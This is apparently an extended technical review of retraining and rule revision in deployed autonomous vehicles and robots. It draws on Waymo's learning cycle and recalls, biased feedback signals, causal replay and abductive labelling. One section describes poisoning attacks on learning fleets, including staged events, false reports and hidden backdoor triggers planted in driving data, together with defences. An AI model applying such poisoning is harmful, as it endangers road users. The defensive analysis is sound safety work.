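# Retraining neural models and revising rules in deployed autonomous systems: lifelong learning and safety assurance

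## The parts of a learning autonomous system and what its approval covers

Autonomous vehicles, mobile robots and drones act in the physical world without a person directing each movement. Many combine a neural network that interprets sensor data with explicit rules that limit what the machine may do. The network's behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers write the rules and can read them. Developers can change both the network and the rules after the machine enters service, in response to collisions, near misses, needless stops, complaints or operators' corrections. Repeated learning of this kind is called lifelong or continual learning. It complicates safety assurance, which means showing with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, because engineers gathered their evidence before the change.

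### From sensors to action

Such a system processes information in stages. Cameras, radar, force sensors or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw measurements. The perception network turns these into objects and properties, such as a person at a certain position. The rules use this information in the form of predicates, which are statements such as "pedestrian ahead" that are true or false of the current situation. The rule base is the set of conditions, limits and priorities that refer to these predicates. A simple rule might require the vehicle to brake whenever "pedestrian ahead" is true and the distance is below a set limit. A planner then selects actions that satisfy the rules, and a controller converts them into steering angles or motor torques.

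The network has to give the rules more than labels. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda that grew out of a seminar in Shonan, Japan, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want each statement to include its units, the time for which it holds, its uncertainty and the evidence behind it. They also want an explicit "unknown" for cases where the network has no adequate basis for an answer. Their reason is that rules take predicates as given. If the network leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, the vehicle can hit the pedestrian even when the reasoning about that description is flawless. Any proof about the rule base therefore holds only if the predicates match the world.

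Production systems divide the work in different ways. On the vehicles of the US robotaxi operator Waymo, a generative model proposes a trajectory and a separate validation layer verifies it, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer also uses AI and checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The rules in this system apply to a finished plan, and they are less cleanly separated from the network than in the simple chain.

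The system's actions also change its surroundings and therefore its next inputs, which engineers call a closed loop. When a car brakes, for example, the driver behind brakes too, and the next camera images differ from what they would otherwise have been. Waymo compares testing on recorded data to stepping into a video replay, in which the other traffic moves but does not react to the car, so the company also tests in simulations where the traffic reacts. In a learning system, a change to a braking rule also changes the images that the perception network will have to interpret, because a car that brakes early gets into different situations from one that brakes late.

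### A screw-fastening robot

*Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) proposes a Bosch design for a factory robot that fastens small screws in car assembly. The design shows the parts of a learning autonomous system at a small scale. The paper reports no experiment, so its numbers are only illustrative.

Cameras on the robot's wrist and overhead supply colour images with depth. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, turns these into facts with confidences between 0 and 1. In the worked example, the model identifies the object as a screw with confidence 0.93, its thread size as M3 (a nominal diameter of 3 mm) with confidence 0.70, and its length as 10 mm with confidence 0.65. The product's design data add that the hole has an M3 thread and that the part is an aluminium alloy, both with confidence 1.00. The system stores all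 these facts in a knowledge graph, a database of statements that link things to their properties.

The planner then queries the graph and finds that the screw fits the hole, that it requires a Phillips driver, and that the maximum torque is 0.6 newton-metres (Nm). The torque limit comes from a table with an entry for each combination of thread size and material. The planner produces five steps (pick, align, insert, tighten, verify the torque) and checks them against the rules before the robot moves. During tightening, the torque must stay at or below 0.6 Nm. The robot also aborts if torque rises too steeply as the screw turns, a sign that the screw has gone in crooked and is cutting across the thread (cross-threading). The robot then reverses, realigns and tries again, and calls for help if that fails.

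The torque limit depends on the thread and material of the hole, which the design data supply, so misreading the screw does not change the limit. The compatibility check also depends on the camera's reading of the screw, which has a confidence of 0.70, so a misreading can make the check wrong. The design allows the planner to hold back when confidence is low, though Wickramarachchi and colleagues give no threshold.

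The system records the outcome of every attempt in both the knowledge graph and a store of training data, then uses these records for three kinds of update. The first retrains the perception network and corrects its confidences. The second revises the facts, rules and tables in the knowledge base. For example, after repeated cross-threading, the torque limit for M3 screws in this alloy falls from 0.60 to 0.55 Nm, subject to review by a human expert. The third tunes the planner and the robot's motor skills, including when to retry and when to call for help.

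The reviewer would need to examine that reduction carefully, even though it seems cautious. Clamping force is roughly proportional to torque when friction stays the same, so a screw tightened to the new limit clamps its joint with about 8 per cent less force. A lower limit also would not prevent cross-threading caused by poor alignment or a misread thread size.

### Changed weights, changed rules, and how a change reaches the machine

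The torque revision changes one number in one row of a table. An expert can read it, name the screws it affects, and reverse it. Retraining the network changes many weights at once, and engineers cannot expect to find a single weight that stands for "M3 thread". To learn what has changed, they must run the old and new networks on the same images and compare the results, and the comparison covers only the images they thought to include.

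A changed weight can also alter the effect of a rule that nobody edited. Suppose, to extend the Bosch example, that the planner accepts a thread reading only if its confidence is above 0.75. At 0.70, the screw goes to a person. If retraining raises the confidence for the same screw to 0.80, the robot fastens it unaided. The unchanged rule now permits an action it used to block. This is one route to rule drift, the gradual movement of the rules' effect away from the approved version. In the Bosch proposal, the expert reviews only changes to the knowledge base. New network weights must stay consistent with the explicit constraints, but no person signs them off. This looks like a gap, since either kind of change can alter which screws the robot fastens.

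Updates also differ in how they reach the machine. For an offline update, developers change and test a copy of the system away from the operating machine, then release it as a new version. Waymo, for example, uses automated tools and rider feedback to find driving that needs work, labels the relevant data, retrains its models, and validates them in simulation and then under its safety framework. In on-board learning, the system changes itself while it operates, with no release step. The controller in *Neural Barriers* (2026), for example, relies on a learned model to keep a machine within safe limits. It always uses the last model to have finished training while the next one trains on fresh operating data. Because new models go into use without a release test, the method puts an error margin around each model's predictions. It computes the margin from data that arrived after the model took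 over, and starts again with each new model.

Speed is a poor guide to the kind of update a system uses. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper in favour of learning after deployment, describes Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool whose developers collect data and roll out new models in cycles of one and a half to two hours. Each model is still a distinct release that somebody could test and withdraw, whereas a controller that adjusts itself in the middle of a task produces no distinct release.

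### What an approval covers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the screw robot, the top claim might be that it fastens M3 screws in one alloy, on one production line, with an acceptably low risk to the people nearby. Narrower claims, for example about how it reads thread sizes or about its emergency stop, would support the top claim, and each would be supported by tests, proofs or operating records. The first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted on 24 June 2026, follows a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

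The top claim has to be specific. In the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the top claim specifies the versions of the system and its models, the tasks, the robot's body and tools, the operating domain, the division of authority between people and machine, and the criteria for acceptable risk. Operating conditions are the circumstances in which the claim holds. They include roads, weather and traffic for a vehicle, and lighting, parts and how close people may come for the screw robot. The approved baseline is the version of the system on which engineers gathered the accepted evidence, together with its operating conditions. The robot's baseline would include the network's weights, the planner, the arm, the cameras, and a knowledge graph whose torque table contains the value 0.60.

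Approval covers one version of a system because a test result describes only the software that was tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) applies this point to language models. After release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. The paper treats the loss of certification as the main drawback of further learning, ahead of the cost of computing. The same holds for a perception network, where a small improvement in average performance can hide a regression, a behaviour that was right before the update and is wrong after it.

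An update need not invalidate all the earlier evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends an impact analysis, which traces the claims and evidence that a change affects, after events such as fine-tuning a model, recalibrating a sensor or fitting a new tool. A minor change may then need only targeted tests. For AI systems that change continually, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses claims with a versioned scope, supported by comparisons between the new and old configurations. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve readiness criteria that the company applies to safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle types. On-board learning fits this arrangement badly and raises its own legal questions, because the system can leave its baseline without anyone deciding that it should.

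### Why an unchanged system also carries risk

Evidence about a system's safety applies to a specific version, but Behdin and colleagues argue that never changing that version is not necessarily the safest course, because conditions change even when the software does not. They list four sources of change: the system's own actions alter its surroundings; seasons change and hardware ages; people revise the goals, for instance through new regulations; and situations arise that training never covered. Even an industrial arm that repeats one task all day loses accuracy as its joints wear. The paper's test environment was a pendulum whose joint friction builds up. A fixed controller eventually failed there, while one that went on learning kept its performance.

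The effect of a changed world on old evidence is easy to put in numbers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, describe operating conditions as a probability distribution over driving scenarios, so that the frequency of each scenario counts as well as its presence on a list. The chance of failure per scenario is then

failure rate = sum over all scenarios of (frequency of the scenario × chance that the system fails in it).

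The first factor, how often a scenario occurs, depends on the world, and the second, how often the system fails in it, depends on the system. In their example of one city, adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of autumn and winter driving and 9 per cent of spring and summer driving. Suppose a vehicle fails in one adverse scenario in a thousand and never otherwise. Its failure rate is then 14 per 100,000 scenarios in autumn and winter and 9 per 100,000 in spring and summer. Evidence from spring and summer alone would understate the autumn and winter rate by more than a third, even with no change to the software.

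One example is the power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time nearly a third of the city lost power. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests piled up, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis "froze and caused traffic jams". The procedure had not changed, but the outage and the fleet were larger than before. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives vehicles information about regional outages so that they can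 cross more decisively. Because the update relaxes a precaution, it needs its own safety evidence.

The safety case needs updating even when the software doesn't change. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats field evidence as the main reason to revise the safety argument for an automated vehicle, and new laws and standards as further reasons.

Behdin and colleagues go further and conclude that a deployed system with a usable measure of its own performance should never stop learning. Their evidence supports updating better than it supports on-board learning. They accept periodic retraining as a form of adaptation and object mainly to people deciding when it happens. For a machine that can injure someone, that decision is also an opportunity to test the system, and Waymo could respond to the outage with an ordinary release. Their argument also depends on reliable feedback,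 and they concede that a degrading sensor may report misleading observations and corrupt the signal from which the system learns.

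## Collecting feedback from operation

Outcome feedback refers to the signals that prompt an update, such as collisions and complaints. Developers use it to choose which situations to study and to build retraining examples. These signals are all by-products of ordinary operation, and each is incomplete.

### What each signal can show

An autonomous vehicle involved in a collision may not have been at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and concluded that the company probably could not have prevented most of them.

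Collisions are also too rare to guide frequent updates, and press coverage is a poor substitute for a full count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from a database of media reports with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing on its roads. The two series agreed barely more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Raw counts stayed flat while miles driven grew, so the counts alone would have hidden a fall in the rate per mile.

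Near misses are more common. Engineers often identify them by time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would meet if both kept their speed and direction, and count every case below a threshold. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that such a count does not by itself show how likely a crash is. Analysts can estimate that likelihood with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, by fitting a curve to the closest encounters and extending it to the point of collision. Researchers have done this with data from autonomous vehicles' own sensors on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. If a developer assesses its own vehicles this way, some of the worst near misses may go unrecorded, because the software cannot compute the distance to a pedestrian that the perception network failed to detect.

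Hard braking is easy to record. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking by cars using Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Braking events appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did, and segments with more hard braking had higher crash rates even after the analysis accounted for road type, ramps and lanes. The link was about ten times stronger in Virginia than in California (regression coefficients of 0.23 and 0.02), so a figure from one state does not apply to another. The finding is also about road segments, and deceleration alone does not show whether a single hard stop was a mistake or the right response to a child running out. California now collects braking events from companies that are testing vehicles, but it dropped a plan to make them describe the causes because of the work involved,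 according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

When a human driver corrects the system, the correction gives an example of what to do instead, which makes it attractive for training. But drivers also take over out of caution or as a matter of routine. California used to require a report of every such takeover, known as a disengagement, but has stopped because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the California DMV. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that the totals also depended on the routes, vehicles and testing strategies that each company chose. They therefore never supported a fair comparison between companies.

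Takeovers are more useful when developers examine them one at a time. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. Its method searches the period before each takeover for the first moment at which another road user did something unlike anything in the driving model's training history. If it finds no such moment, it treats the takeover as casual and discards it. It correctly found no cause in 92.5 per cent of 2,400 frames of normal driving. However, a vehicle can also drive badly in a familiar situation, and the method would then discard the evidence. Training that started at the moment of takeover brought almost no improvement, because the mistake had come earlier. Training from randomly chosen moments left the car stuck in 39 per cent of test cases with a crossing pedestrian or cyclist.

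Complaints from people outside the company may identify problems that its software does not detect. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) counted 73 complaints to the city of Austin in about a year and a half, 31 of them from fire and police officials. By March 2026 the city had documented 230 issues, including collisions, blocked traffic and vehicles that ignored police directions, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page says that nobody has validated these reports and that the log may miss events. Complaints can therefore reveal a type of problem, but they do not show how often it happens.

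### Waymo's learning cycle

Waymo's accounts of 2025 and 2026 together describe how the company turns driving records into a new version of its software:

1. A critic, which is a model that grades driving, searches the records of driverless trips and flags poor behaviour. It looks for unsafe or unlawful driving, and also for awkward turns and uncomfortable braking. Feedback from riders and communities adds further cases.
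2. The company generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, to serve as training examples.
3. Automatic labelling software sorts the relevant data into categories.
4. Engineers retrain the driving models.
5. The new version drives in simulation, and the critic checks whether the fault has gone.
6. The company releases the version only if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

A second, faster cycle runs entirely in simulation, where the driving model receives rewards and penalties for its actions. According to Waymo, the critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. People could not watch that much driving, so they mostly see what the critic selects.

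A better path than the recorded one is hard to generate because nobody drove it. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed method, tried on 11,162 takeovers recorded by production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. People often intervene late, and a model that copies their corrections learns to react late. Ren and colleagues therefore shifted the recorded corrections earlier, by between half a second and two and a half seconds, and added varied versions of the model's own plans. They then trained a scoring network to rank these candidates, partly on good human driving and partly by penalizing what the car had been doing just before a takeover. A candidate replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scored clearly higher.

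They tested the results in 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original model succeeded in 71 per cent of them, direct copying of the humans in 75 per cent, and the full method in 82 per cent. But direct copying lowered success from 86.9 to 84.9 per cent when another vehicle cut in. Replacing the recorded path whenever any candidate scored higher changed more than twice as many training examples as the selective rule did, and worked slightly less well. The surrounding traffic in these scenes followed its recorded path whatever the car did, so the gains on real roads could differ.

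### Outcomes that never enter the record

A record of operation contains only the results of actions the system took. If a car waits for a pedestrian at the kerb, no sensor can show what would have happened if the car had driven on. The cameras show whether the pedestrian crossed, but the pedestrian may have crossed because the car had stopped.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In lending, for example, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can push a model as far from the right answer as its permitted settings allow. In their example, put in terms of loans, every applicant would repay, but the bank rejects 90 per cent of them because they have a trait that the current model counts against them. The bank therefore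 has repayment records only for the other 10 per cent. Retraining on these records makes the model rely on the trait as heavily as it can, whereas retraining on everyone would make it ignore the trait. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, because the rejected applicants would still be missing.

The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose is to set upper and lower limits on the chance of each unseen outcome, and to train against the worst case within those limits. For a simple linear model, the distance between one round of this training and one round with every outcome visible is at most

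a constant × the average over all cases of (1 if the outcome is unseen, otherwise 0) × (upper limit − lower limit).

The error shrinks if the system observes more outcomes or if engineers can justify narrower limits. In lending experiments, the method performed nearly as well as training with complete information. For driving, the limits might come from simulation or test tracks, and the result would depend on the quality of those sources.

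Exploration is the more common remedy: the system sometimes takes an action it would normally reject, in order to see the result. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) treats such random decisions as a requirement when the outcomes of rejected actions are missing. A bank can explore this way because it can afford a few bad loans, but a robotaxi company cannot send cars past pedestrians they would normally stop for, because one might step into the road.

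Reporting adds a further bias towards needless stops, which give witnesses such as the rider and the driver behind a reason to complain. A near miss is over in a second, and the rider may not notice it. Many near misses in San Francisco go unrecorded, according to The Frisc, a local news site. Official rules have the same bias. Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies whose driverless vehicles are in full deployment must report collisions and immobilisations, meaning stops that need manual intervention, but need not report near misses. The rules require reports of braking events only for vehicles in testing.

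However, complaint logs do not always lean towards needless stops. Near misses made up nearly 30 per cent of the incidents in the Austin records that Axios obtained. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists as well as disrupted emergency responses. A frightened cyclist may be more likely to call the city than a bored passenger. These sources do not establish what share of needless stops or near misses goes unreported, so a developer would have to estimate the bias for its own fleet.

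### Four hundred needless stops and one near miss

A hypothetical example shows how much this estimate matters. Suppose the cars in a fleet stop when their network estimates a more than 5 per cent chance that a pedestrian will step out. In one month, the fleet logs 400 needless stops and one near miss, in which a car should have stopped but did not. The developers consider raising the threshold to 10 per cent, which would halve the needless stops and double the near misses, or lowering it to 2.5 per cent, which would double the needless stops and halve the near misses. They consider one near miss as bad as 100 needless stops.

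Now suppose the log contains every needless stop but only 1 of the 20 near misses that happened. The table gives the monthly gain or loss from each change, measured in needless stops.

| Change to the threshold | Effect on needless stops | Result if the log is complete | Result if there were really 20 near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise to 10% | 200 fewer | Gain of 100 | Loss of 1,800 |
| Lower to 2.5% | 400 more | Loss of 350 | Gain of 600 |

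The developers ought to lower the threshold, although the logged data, taken at face value, support raising it. Weighting near misses heavily did not prevent this mistake, because the weight applies only to the near misses that someone logged. With these numbers, raising the threshold is right only if fewer than two near misses happened, and lowering it is right if more than eight did.

Even if the log is complete, one event in a month is statistically compatible with a long-run average of up to about five and a half a month, and at that rate raising the threshold would already be a mistake. The next month's log would not show the error either, because about 200 needless stops and two near misses would look like a successful update with a little bad luck.

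Developers can reduce the problem by having people review a random sample of driving that nobody complained about. If reviewers watched a twentieth of the month's driving and found one unlogged near miss, the best estimate for the month would be about 20. That estimate would be very rough, but it would be reason enough to check further before raising the threshold.

### Training on the system's own labels

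Automatic labelling saves human work, but it can also make mistakes permanent. Suppose the perception network overlooks people partly hidden behind parked vans. If the labelling software uses a similar network, it may mark those scenes as empty. Retraining then gives the perception network more examples in which a half-hidden person is labelled as empty road. A test set labelled by the same software would not reveal the error.

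Self-labelling can still help. Ren and colleagues also trained a version only on targets from the model itself, with the scoring network choosing the best of the model's 32 plans for each scene. This version succeeded in 73 per cent of the test scenes, slightly more than the original model and slightly fewer than the version trained to copy the humans. It still relied on some outside information, because the scoring network had learned from human driving and takeovers.

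A greater risk arises when components that should check one another share an origin. Waymo builds its driving model, simulator and critic by adapting one foundation model, a large general network, to each task. Waymo presents this shared origin as a strength, but all three components could also inherit the foundation model's weaknesses. If it represents people on mobility scooters poorly, the car may misjudge them, the simulator may seldom produce them, and the critic may not flag the errors.

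The nearest measurements come from language models that grade answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine such models was worth, using the formula

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and that some judges greatly overrate models from their own provider. Choosing judges from different companies only partly solves the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*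 (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that a panel cannot by itself correct an error that all its members share.

These results may overstate the danger for driving. A driving critic works after the event and can use what happened next. For example, a pedestrian who was hidden at one moment may be in full view two seconds later. Waymo also recognises the problem and says that without a discerning critic the driving model risks "grading its own homework". Its engineers examine the most complex cases, expert judgment supplements the measurements before a release, and the validation layer on the vehicle remains as a backstop.

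Human review helps most where it does not depend on the critic. If reviewers see only the cases the critic flags, they cannot find the faults it misses. Collisions, complaints and random samples of driving can provide cases that the critic did not select. For language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each judge against known correct answers for the model it grades. The equivalent for a driving critic would be to have people grade a random sample of trips without seeing the critic's grades, and then count the faults it missed.

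### Poisoned data, staged events and false reports

An attacker could also put errors into the record on purpose. Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data to make a model worse in general or misbehave in particular circumstances. An attacker targeting a learning fleet might alter stored data or labels, stage events in front of the vehicles, or file false reports. A false report is probably the easiest to catch, because the vehicle's own record should show where it was and what it did. A staged event is harder to catch because the sensors accurately record a real event.

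According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an attacker usually needs access to much of a system's data to degrade it, but a targeted attack can succeed with a few well-chosen examples. Kalra (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, found that small, simple edits to a set of demonstrations were also enough to plant a hidden weakness in models trained to imitate them.

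*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) studied staged movements by other vehicles as a hidden trigger for bad driving. It poisoned between 10 and 40 per cent of the training data for simulated driving agents. The agents' scores in normal driving hardly changed, so an ordinary performance test could easily have missed the attack. An outsider could not stage a tenth of everything a large fleet records, but retraining sets are far smaller because developers pick out the unusual events. A tenth of the takeovers that Ren and colleagues used would be about 1,100 segments.

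Routine processing does not reliably remove poisoned data. Developers often enlarge a dataset with artificial variations of its examples, which tends to dilute an attack. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* (Lazrag and Gonzalez-Manzano, 2026) tested this on three-dimensional point clouds, the kind of data lidar produces. The poisoning survived, spread into the generated examples and disturbed the classifiers trained on them. Poisoning can also spread between machines that learn from one another. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), wrong labels at some vehicles gradually corrupted learning at others several links away, although the task was to detect network attacks.

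An attacker can try to poison the training data each time a model is retrained. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that models that keep learning resist conventional poisoning better than models trained once. But it lists slow poisoning over many learning cycles as a topic for future research, so there is little basis yet for judging how well a fleet would withstand it.

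One defence is to keep a provenance record for every training example, listing the vehicle, time and software version it came from and who or what labelled it. The record does not prove that an example is genuine, but if a source turns out to be bad, engineers can find and remove everything it supplied, then retrain. Another defence is quarantine, which keeps new examples out of the training set until someone has compared them with data from other sensors or vehicles, or has trained trial versions of the model with and without them. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a related filter that cleans suspect data based on its similarity to verified examples.

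Developers can also limit how many examples any one source contributes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) fine-tuned a steering network on a video with difficult lighting and calculated a guaranteed upper bound on its average error if an attacker had altered the labels of up to a given number of examples. The bound rose with that number, and rose much faster when the attacker could change each label by more. If no source may supply more than that number of examples, the guarantee covers any one dishonest source, but not several working together.

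These defences can suppress reports of rare dangers. The near miss in the stopping example is one report from one source, so a filter that discounts isolated reports would discard the most valuable entry in the log. Developers can avoid this by sending such a report to a human investigator immediately, but keeping it out of the training set until it is confirmed.

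## Tracing a failure to the network or to the rules

A collision or near miss does not show whether developers should retrain the network or revise the rules. In 2026, Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles after some of its robotaxis drove into closed construction zones on freeways. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and updated in July, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first fault calls for a change to the rules, or to the part of a learned planner that sets priorities, and the second for a change to the perception network.

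In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs that they had not recognised. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones into a lane under construction, and the filing gives both explanations only for these seven. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes. In its NHTSA filing of 17 June, Waymo promised new operating procedures, and software that would keep cars out of construction zones and detect when a car was inside one, but gave no details of the changes. By July the company had released an update that improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher against other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Making these changes together was a reasonable way to get the cars back on the freeway, but even if no car enters a closed lane again, that will not show which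 fault caused the earlier events. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* mentions only the failure to recognise closures in its opening sentence, which is half of Waymo's explanation.

The source of the failure is clearer in some recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. The network had found the hazard, but the response was wrong.

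### Replaying the event with one part corrected

If a car hits the vehicle in front, the network may have failed to detect that vehicle, the prediction software may not have predicted that it would brake, the planner may have reacted too weakly, or the controller may have applied the brakes late. An error in one component often does no harm, because later components tolerate it. Engineers therefore cannot assume that the first error they find in the log caused the crash.

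Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, instead ask what would have happened if one component had worked perfectly. They use the fatal Uber crash of 2018 to explain why. The test car's software detected a pedestrian pushing a bicycle 5.2 seconds before the impact, but classified her as a stationary vehicle and later as an unknown stationary object. Each reclassification erased the record of her movement, and the software mispredicted her path. The log alone is not enough to determine whether correct classification would have led to a correct prediction, or whether the planner could have handled anyone crossing there.

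Wan and colleagues rerun the failed scenario in a simulator, replacing one or more components with idealised substitutes. The simulator holds the true position and future path of every object, so it can supply perfect perception and prediction. It can also provide perfect control by moving the car exactly along the planned path. Nobody has a perfect planner, so they begin by idealising everything else. If the violation persists, they attribute it to the planner. If it disappears, they idealise the other components one at a time until they find one whose correction prevents the violation. A binary search then finds the last moment at which a correct output from that component would have prevented it. When the component is a network, that moment is a good candidate for a retraining example.

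Wan and colleagues tested the method on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. It identified the right component for all eight real bugs and for every fault they planted. It took about 20 minutes at most, whereas an experienced researcher might spend half a day or more on one driving record. Eight real bugs is a small sample, though. The team could reconstruct only six usable bugs from 9,711 merged code changes, and took the other two from earlier work.

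Seven of the eight bugs were in planning. In one, the car stopped for two obstacles entirely outside its lane because a fixed setting governed its response to stationary objects. Retraining the network would not have helped. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) likewise reports that failures are often concentrated in the planning module. Developers who respond to every incident by adding training data will therefore often be changing the wrong part.

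For a system with a perception network and a rule base, the same idea requires two replays. In the first, engineers correct the predicates and keep the old rules. For a construction zone, for example, they would set "construction zone ahead" to true from the moment the cones came into view. In the second, they keep the network's original output and correct the rules. The table gives the four possible results, with hypothetical examples.

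| Corrected perception, old rules | Old perception, corrected rules | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure disappears | Failure remains | The network needs repair | The rules would have kept the car out, but the network never reported the zone |
| Failure remains | Failure disappears | The rules need repair | The network reported the zone, but the rules treated a slow truck as the greater danger |
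| Failure disappears | Failure disappears | Either change is enough | The network gave the zone a 40 per cent chance, and the rules ignored anything below 50 |
| Failure remains | Failure remains | Both changes are necessary, or the cause is elsewhere | The network missed the zone, and the rules would have ranked it too low anyway |

If neither change works alone, engineers need a third replay with both corrections. If the failure then disappears, both parts need repair. If it remains, the cause may be the controller, or the car may have had no safe option left.

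If either change alone prevents the failure, engineers cannot tell from the replays whether the network or the rule was at fault. They then have to compare the network's output with the actual scene, and the rule with what its writers intended. In the example, the network was underconfident about a real zone, but arguably a 40 per cent chance of driving among road workers should also slow a car down. Waymo's decision to slow its cars when they *may* be in a zone is a rule change of this kind, and it helps even when recognition is imperfect.

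Wan and colleagues assume that only one component is faulty. If both the planner and the network need repair, their procedure stops at the planner, because the violation persists under perfect perception, and the network's fault goes unreported. They argue that double faults are very unlikely. Because Waymo's cars had driven up to 18,000 miles between disengagements, Wan and colleagues put the chance that a given bug appears in any one mile below 1 in 18,000, and the chance of two independent bugs near the square of that. But the faults may not be independent. The calculation also covers all driving, whereas engineers investigate only failures. A good system survives most single faults because another part compensates, so double faults should be more common among the failures that remain.

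The replay with corrected rules is the weaker of the two because engineers have no perfect rule base to substitute and must test a candidate. They should also run the candidate on ordinary drives before treating it as a correction, since a rule that stopped the car at every traffic cone, for example, would also keep it out of construction zones. For an event on a real road, someone must first reconstruct the scene to establish what was there. Wan and colleagues took this information directly from their simulator.

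### Inferring the labels from the outcome

When the replays point to the network, developers need correct labels to retrain it. Labelling every object by hand is expensive, but the correct action is often known. Abductive learning works backwards from that action, using the rules to infer which of the network's labels must have been wrong. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the procedure, which in driving terms runs as follows:

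1. The network labels the scene.
2. The developers supply the action that would have been correct.
3. The algorithm searches for combinations of labels from which the rules yield that action.
4. It picks the combination closest to the network's own labels.
5. It trains the network on the combination it picked.

Suppose the rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise to go. The network detects neither, the car drives on, and a safety driver has to brake. The correct action was "stop", which follows from a pedestrian, a red light, or both. If the closest explanation is the one that changes the fewest of the network's labels, the first two tie at one change each. If the algorithm then breaks the tie by the network's confidence, which was 0.30 for a pedestrian and 0.10 for a red light, it labels the scene "pedestrian" and retrains the network on that label. But if the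 driver actually braked for a red light hidden by glare, the retraining teaches the network to label a red light as a pedestrian.

A needless stop is easier to correct because "go" follows only if there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so knowing that "go" was right determines both labels. The method is therefore most reliable for needless stops, which complaint logs may already overrepresent, and least reliable for missed stops, which matter most.

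Abductive learning also assumes the rules are correct. If they did not cover flooded roads and the driver braked for a flood, the algorithm would still have to attribute the stop to a pedestrian or a red light, and it would train the network to detect something that was not there. This is a good reason to do the replays first.

### Correct actions from wrong concepts

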